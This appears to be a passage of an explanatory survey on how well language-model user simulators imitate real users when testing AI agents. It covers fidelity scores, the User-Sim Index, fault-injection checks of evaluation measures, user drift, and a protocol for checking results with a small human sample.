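Here $c_{ij}$ is 1 if the simulator meets criterion j in conversation i, and 0 otherwise. A conversation fails if the simulator misses any criterion. Tasks have 5.7 criteria on average, so a simulator that met each one 96% of the time would score only about 79%.

The agent was GPT-5.5 throughout, and seven models took turns as the user.

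| Simulator | Agent's success (%) | Conversations without a breach (%) | Cost per conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 79.6 | 86.4 | $0.056 |
| Gemma 31B | 73.7 | 84.5 | $0.018 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.4 | 77.8 | $0.184 |
| Gemma 26B | 72.0 | 75.9 | $0.015 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 72.0 | 75.2 | $0.006 |
| Qwen3.6-35B | 77.9 | 61.2 | $0.025 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 64.4 | 59.9 | $0.014 |

The simulated user committed a breach in 24.4% of the conversations in which the agent succeeded. The most common breach was giving information too early. One simulated telephone customer opened with "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002", although the task was meant to test whether the agent would ask for these details.

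A developer couldn't find this fault by looking at success rates. Early disclosure by the simulated user lowered the agent's success rate by only about 4 points on average, compared with about 52 points for straying from the goal, which was much rarer. In at least half of the comparisons, success was higher with early disclosure. But in successful conversations with early disclosure, the agent made about one fewer tool call and asked fewer questions. It received the same reward for an easier task, so an agent in training would get less practice at finding things out.

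Jain and Sandhu stress that their score measures how well a simulator obeys its instructions, not how realistic it is. The two can conflict, because the simulators are told to wait until the agent asks for each piece of information, while a real customer who has called a phone company before may well start with her name and number. In the WildChat conversations that Gul and colleagues studied, real users had conveyed more than half of their goal by the end of the first message. A simulator with a perfect fidelity score could therefore volunteer less information than most people would.

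The overall score also depends on which rules it covers. Without the criteria on early disclosure, Qwen3.6-35B would rise from sixth to third, and Gemma 26B would fall from fourth to last. The grader, Claude, also misses some breaches. In the telephone tasks, a program can check whether the simulated user operated the phone as required, without a language model. The simulator skipped a required action in 54 of 658 conversations, and in 20 of those 54, Claude had applied a directly relevant criterion and marked it as met.

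### Six scores in one index

Zhou and colleagues define their User-Sim Index as

$$\mathrm{USI} = \tfrac{1}{6}\bigl(D_1 + D_2 + D_3 + D_4 + 100(1-\mathrm{ECE}) + 100(1-\mathrm{MAE})\bigr)$$

The four D terms are the average Dice scores for style, information, clarification and reactions to errors, and ECE is the calibration error. MAE, the mean absolute error, is the average gap between the simulator's questionnaire ratings and people's, with every scale converted to run from 0 to 1. For DeepSeek-V3.1, which had the highest index, the calculation is (45.1 + 86.6 + 74.5 + 87.6 + 88.1 + 74.3)/6 = 76.0.

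A developer who chooses a simulator by the average can choose the wrong one. GPT-5.1 has an index of 73.5 and GPT-4o has 71.2, but GPT-4o's calibration error is only 9.6 points, compared with 17.2 for GPT-5.1. GPT-4o is therefore the better choice for estimating how often an agent will succeed with people. Its advantage in calibration adds only 1.3 points to its index, less than the 2.6 points GPT-5.1 gains from its more human style.

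Two headline scores may also be averages of different terms. If a simulator hasn't filled in the questionnaire, the index is the average of the other five terms. Claude 3 Haiku's questionnaire ratings were unusually close to people's, so leaving them out would lower its score from 61.8 to 58.5 without any change in how it played the customer.

The index seems fairly robust to the choice of agent. The ranking of simulators stayed largely the same when Zhou and colleagues replaced GPT-5.2 with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent. They recommend reporting behaviour, task outcomes and ratings separately alongside the index, which would let readers immediately see how GPT-5.1 and GPT-4o differ.

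SimulatorArena compares simulators' ratings of AI assistants with people's. In its 909 conversations, people worked with an assistant on a mathematics problem or a document and rated how well it did. The best simulators were given a profile of each person's background and writing style, and their ratings had a rank correlation of about 0.7 with people's on both tasks (1 would mean identical rankings). This is good evidence that simulated ratings are informative, but a correlation can't detect a constant bias, such as rating every assistant one point too high.

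### Would these measures notice a bad simulator?

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues tested the measures themselves by deliberately breaking a simulator. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read real sessions between people and agents and wrote a profile of each user, covering their goal, requirements, writing style and what would count as finished. GPT-5.6 Terra then played that user with a new agent, starting from the user's original opening message and files.

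For each of these replays, the researchers ran a second one with the same session and agent but a faulty simulator. A good measure should score the faulty replay lower than the original replay. Some sessions are much harder than others, so without this pairing, a low score could reflect a hard session rather than a bad simulator.

The researchers applied measures from SimulatorArena, from VISTA (a toolkit for simulating users), from SWE-Together (a test of coding agents with simulated developers) and from the behavioural part of the User-Sim Index. They counted a fault as detected if the 95% interval for the drop in at least one of a project's measures lay entirely above zero.

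| Fault in the simulated user | Earlier projects whose measures detected it |
|---|---|
| Excuses one agent's errors and praises it more | None |
| Stays dissatisfied however good the work is | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Approves work with errors or missing parts | SimulatorArena |
| Stops after about half as many messages as the real user | SWE-Together |
| States every requirement in the first two messages | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
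| Pursues a different goal | VISTA |
| Forgets the requirements in the profile | SWE-Together |
| Writes in a contrasting style | SimulatorArena, SWE-Together |
| Diagnoses bugs and proposes fixes | SimulatorArena, VISTA, SWE-Together |
| Switches to another language | SimulatorArena, VISTA |

SimulatorArena and SWE-Together each detected six of the ten faults, VISTA detected five and the User-Sim Index detected none. The index did better than that result suggests. It compares whole groups of conversations, and its value varied so much between samples of 100 that only a large effect could have counted as a detection. It scored the sound group above the group with a changed writing style in 91% of samples, but that was not consistent enough to count.

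The failure to notice favouritism is more serious, because a biased simulated user can determine which agent wins even when each of its messages looks reasonable. For some projects, the overall score even rose when simulated users approved broken work. A developer who kept only the highest-scoring conversations would then have kept more of the bad ones.

### Three levels of comparison

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues then built their own set of measures, which detected all ten faults. It has three levels.

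The top level compares a ranking of agents based on simulated users' reactions with a reference ranking based on real users' reactions. An agent's satisfaction score is the number of acceptances and completed sessions minus the number of corrections and rejections, divided by the number of labelled reactions.

The middle level compares simulated and real users as groups. It covers what their messages do (report a bug, ask for a change, add a task), features such as length and number of turns, how much of the information comes from the user, and how reactions change after the agent makes an error. The last part uses

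$$S = 100\left(1 - \frac{|\Delta_{\text{sim}} - \Delta_{\text{real}}|}{2}\right)$$

where Δ is how much more often users respond negatively after an error than at other times. This score is lenient. Suppose real users respond negatively 70% of the time after an error and 40% otherwise, so that Δ is 0.3. A simulated user who takes no notice of errors has a Δ of 0 and still scores 85.

The lowest level checks whether the simulated user in each replay keeps the real user's goal and requirements, and writes and judges as that person did. In one replay, a simulated user building a YouTube channel chose a channel about internet mysteries, while the real user had chosen one about alternate history. The replay received full marks on both VISTA's measure of goal consistency and SWE-Together's measure of intent, but the new measure detected a major change of goal.

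It is debatable whether that was a fault. The real user picked alternate history after an agent suggested it, but the new agent could suggest other topics, and she might then have chosen differently. A replay can't show what she would have done, so a strict comparison with the original session will sometimes penalise a simulator for responding sensibly to a new agent.

The profiles can cause a similar problem. One user asked for accurate speech models that would run on an ordinary processor, and the original agent chose two programs. The profile then listed those programs as requirements, so a new agent that found something better could seem to have failed.

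### Six simulators on 351 sessions

The researchers used the three levels to compare six simulators on 351 real sessions in 23 languages. The overall score is the geometric mean of the three level scores (the cube root of their product), so a very low score on one level lowers it more than it would lower an ordinary average.

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Likeness as a group | Likeness to each user | Overall |
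|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 with a profile | 47 | 87 | 83 | 70 |
| SimulatorArena's method (GPT-5-mini) | 57 | 79 | 74 | 69 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with a profile | 42 | 73 | 84 | 64 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with a profile | 40 | 72 | 78 | 61 |
| τ²-bench's method (GPT-4.1) | 33 | 82 | 74 | 59 |
| MIMESIS | 27 | 82 | 61 | 51 |

No simulator does best on every level. Terra preserved individual users' goals and manner best, but it wrote code in its messages about three and a half times as often as real users did. In one session, a gamer complained that his program was "just like not updating". Terra, playing the same gamer, named the faulty line and told the agent how to fix it.

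MIMESIS came last, although it had beaten much larger models on four other tests. This may be partly because it received only a goal and the agent's messages, whereas the profile-based simulators could also see evidence from the files the agent had produced. Still, its results show how much a simulator's ranking depends on the test. For choosing a simulator to compare agents, the first column is more useful than the overall score.

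### What ten out of ten leaves open

Every fault was detected, but a reliable drop in any one measure counted as a detection. A project with more measures therefore had more chances to succeed by luck. If each measure had a 2.5% chance of a false alarm, eight independent measures would produce at least one about 18% of the time. Most of the effects were too clear to be luck. But the researchers chose the faults and designed the measures that caught them, so a fault nobody thought of could still go undetected.

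Some of the detected changes are also too small to be of much practical use. With a user who favoured one agent, agreement with the reference ranking (Kendall's τ) fell by 0.04 on average. With nine agents, reversing the order of a single pair changes τ by 0.056, so the average change detected was smaller than one reversed pair.

Sorting individual replays is harder still. The best of the new measures had an AUC of 0.62 for telling sound replays from faulty ones, where 0.5 is chance. A cut-off that lets through only 5% of the faulty replays would keep just 10% of the sound ones. The measure was much better at telling real conversations from faulty replays, with an AUC of 0.90, but a developer filtering simulated conversations needs to tell sound replays from faulty ones.

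When the researchers replaced 10% to 50% of the sound replays with ones in which the user approved broken work, the new group-level measures detected the change no better than chance (best AUC between 0.45 and 0.49). They separated faulty groups from sound ones perfectly only when every replay in the faulty group was faulty.

Suppose, for example, that real users report a bug in 20% of their messages, the sound simulator does so in 40%, and the faulty one never does. An equal mix of messages from the two simulators would contain bug reports at the real users' rate of 20%, although neither simulator behaves like them.

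Making the simulator stop early had a similar effect. Without this fault, it wrote more messages than real users did, so cutting its conversations short brought their length closer to the human average. The score for what users' messages do rose by 18 points, even though many simulated users had left before checking the work. Other measures, which compare each replay with its original, did detect the fault.

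Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled the reactions of both the simulated users and the real users behind the reference ranking. If it labelled a resigned "ok" as approval, it would make that error in both sets, and the two rankings could agree because of the shared error rather than because the simulated users reacted like real ones.

Human ratings only weakly supported the automated verdicts. Raters who saw a sound replay and its faulty partner identified the faulty one only 56% of the time, counting "unsure" as half correct, while guessing would have scored 50%. Two raters agreed on only about half of the pairs. Many of the faults may be too subtle to matter to a reader. The task may also have confused the raters, since they scored only 68% even when the user had switched languages, which should be obvious.

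### A user who changes with the agent

A simulator also has to behave realistically with agents that didn't exist when its developers checked it. Google Research's ConvApparel tests this with a deliberately unhelpful agent. People shopped for clothes with either a helpful assistant or the unhelpful one, and the researchers tested how well simulators based on conversations with the helpful assistant predicted reactions to the unhelpful one. None of the simulators matched real shoppers' behavior, but those that had learned from human conversations adapted to the unhelpful assistant more realistically than one that had only a prompt.

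A simulated shopper should become annoyed when an assistant is useless, as real shoppers do, but her age, income and experience should stay the same. *The Illusion of Intervention* analyses what happens when such traits change, which it calls user drift. Language models learn from text in which different kinds of people end up in different situations. If a prompt leaves out some of a user's traits, the model may fill them in from the situation, including from how the agent writes. When it does, two agents can end up being tested on different groups of users, so comparing them is no longer a fair experiment.

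Suppose a prompt says only that the user wants a hotel. One agent writes simply and the other uses the jargon of the travel trade, which leads the simulator to play more experienced travellers. Both agents succeed with 80% of frequent travellers and 50% of occasional ones. If 30% of the first agent's users turn out to be frequent travellers and 60% of the second agent's, the success rates are

$$0.3 \times 80\% + 0.7 \times 50\% = 59\% \qquad 0.6 \times 80\% + 0.4 \times 50\% = 68\%$$

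The second agent seems nine points better, although the two are equally good with either kind of traveller. Drift can also hide a real difference if it favours the weaker agent.

A tester can detect drift by measuring something the agent couldn't have affected, which statisticians call a negative control outcome. For example, the tester could ask each simulated user after the conversation how many trips she took last year. If one agent's users average three trips and the other's average eight, the two groups weren't comparable. Similar averages suggest only that the groups match on that trait, and they may still differ on others.

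The remedy is to write the relevant traits into the prompt. According to *The Illusion of Intervention*, adding a few details relevant to the setting can substantially reduce the bias, both in simulated surveys and in conversations with agents. In the hotel example, the tester would state how often each user travels and test both agents with the same mix of users.

### A protocol with a small human sample

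Developers can check a simulator's results by having people repeat only some of the tasks. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing agents on the full set of tasks with simulators, then having people complete a smaller set that covers every domain and includes both easy and hard tasks. The developer then reports whether the agents' ranking and the main conclusions hold.

Several precautions make the human sample more useful. A developer can first use a fidelity check like the one in UserProxyBench to remove simulators that don't follow their instructions, and a negative control to look for drift. Sorting the tasks by their average difficulty across several simulators avoids depending on the peculiarities of one. The sample should include more than one agent, because a ranking can't be tested with only one. If the developer uses one set of human conversations to improve the simulator, the final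 check should use a different set, with other people and tasks.

In a hypothetical example, a developer tests four agents on 500 tasks with simulated users. People then attempt 100 of those tasks with each agent, with the same mix of easy and hard tasks as the full set.

| Agent | Simulated users, all tasks (%) | Simulated users, the 100 tasks (%) | People, the 100 tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 78 | 66 |
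| B | 71 | 70 | 58 |
| C | 69 | 70 | 61 |
| D | 55 | 54 | 43 |

Evaluators can use the human results to correct scores from simulated users. On the 100 shared tasks, agent A did 12 points better with simulated users than with people. Its success rate with simulated users on all 500 tasks was 80%, so a reasonable estimate of its rate with people on those tasks is 80 − 12 = 68%.

The order of B and C differs between simulated users and people, but this is weak evidence that the simulator ranked them wrongly. With 100 conversations per agent, a difference of less than about 14 points could easily be chance. Agent D is at least 15 points behind each of the others with people, so the human sample supports ranking it last but doesn't settle the order of the other three. To confirm an eight-point lead like A's over B, the developer would need nearly 300 human conversations with each agent.
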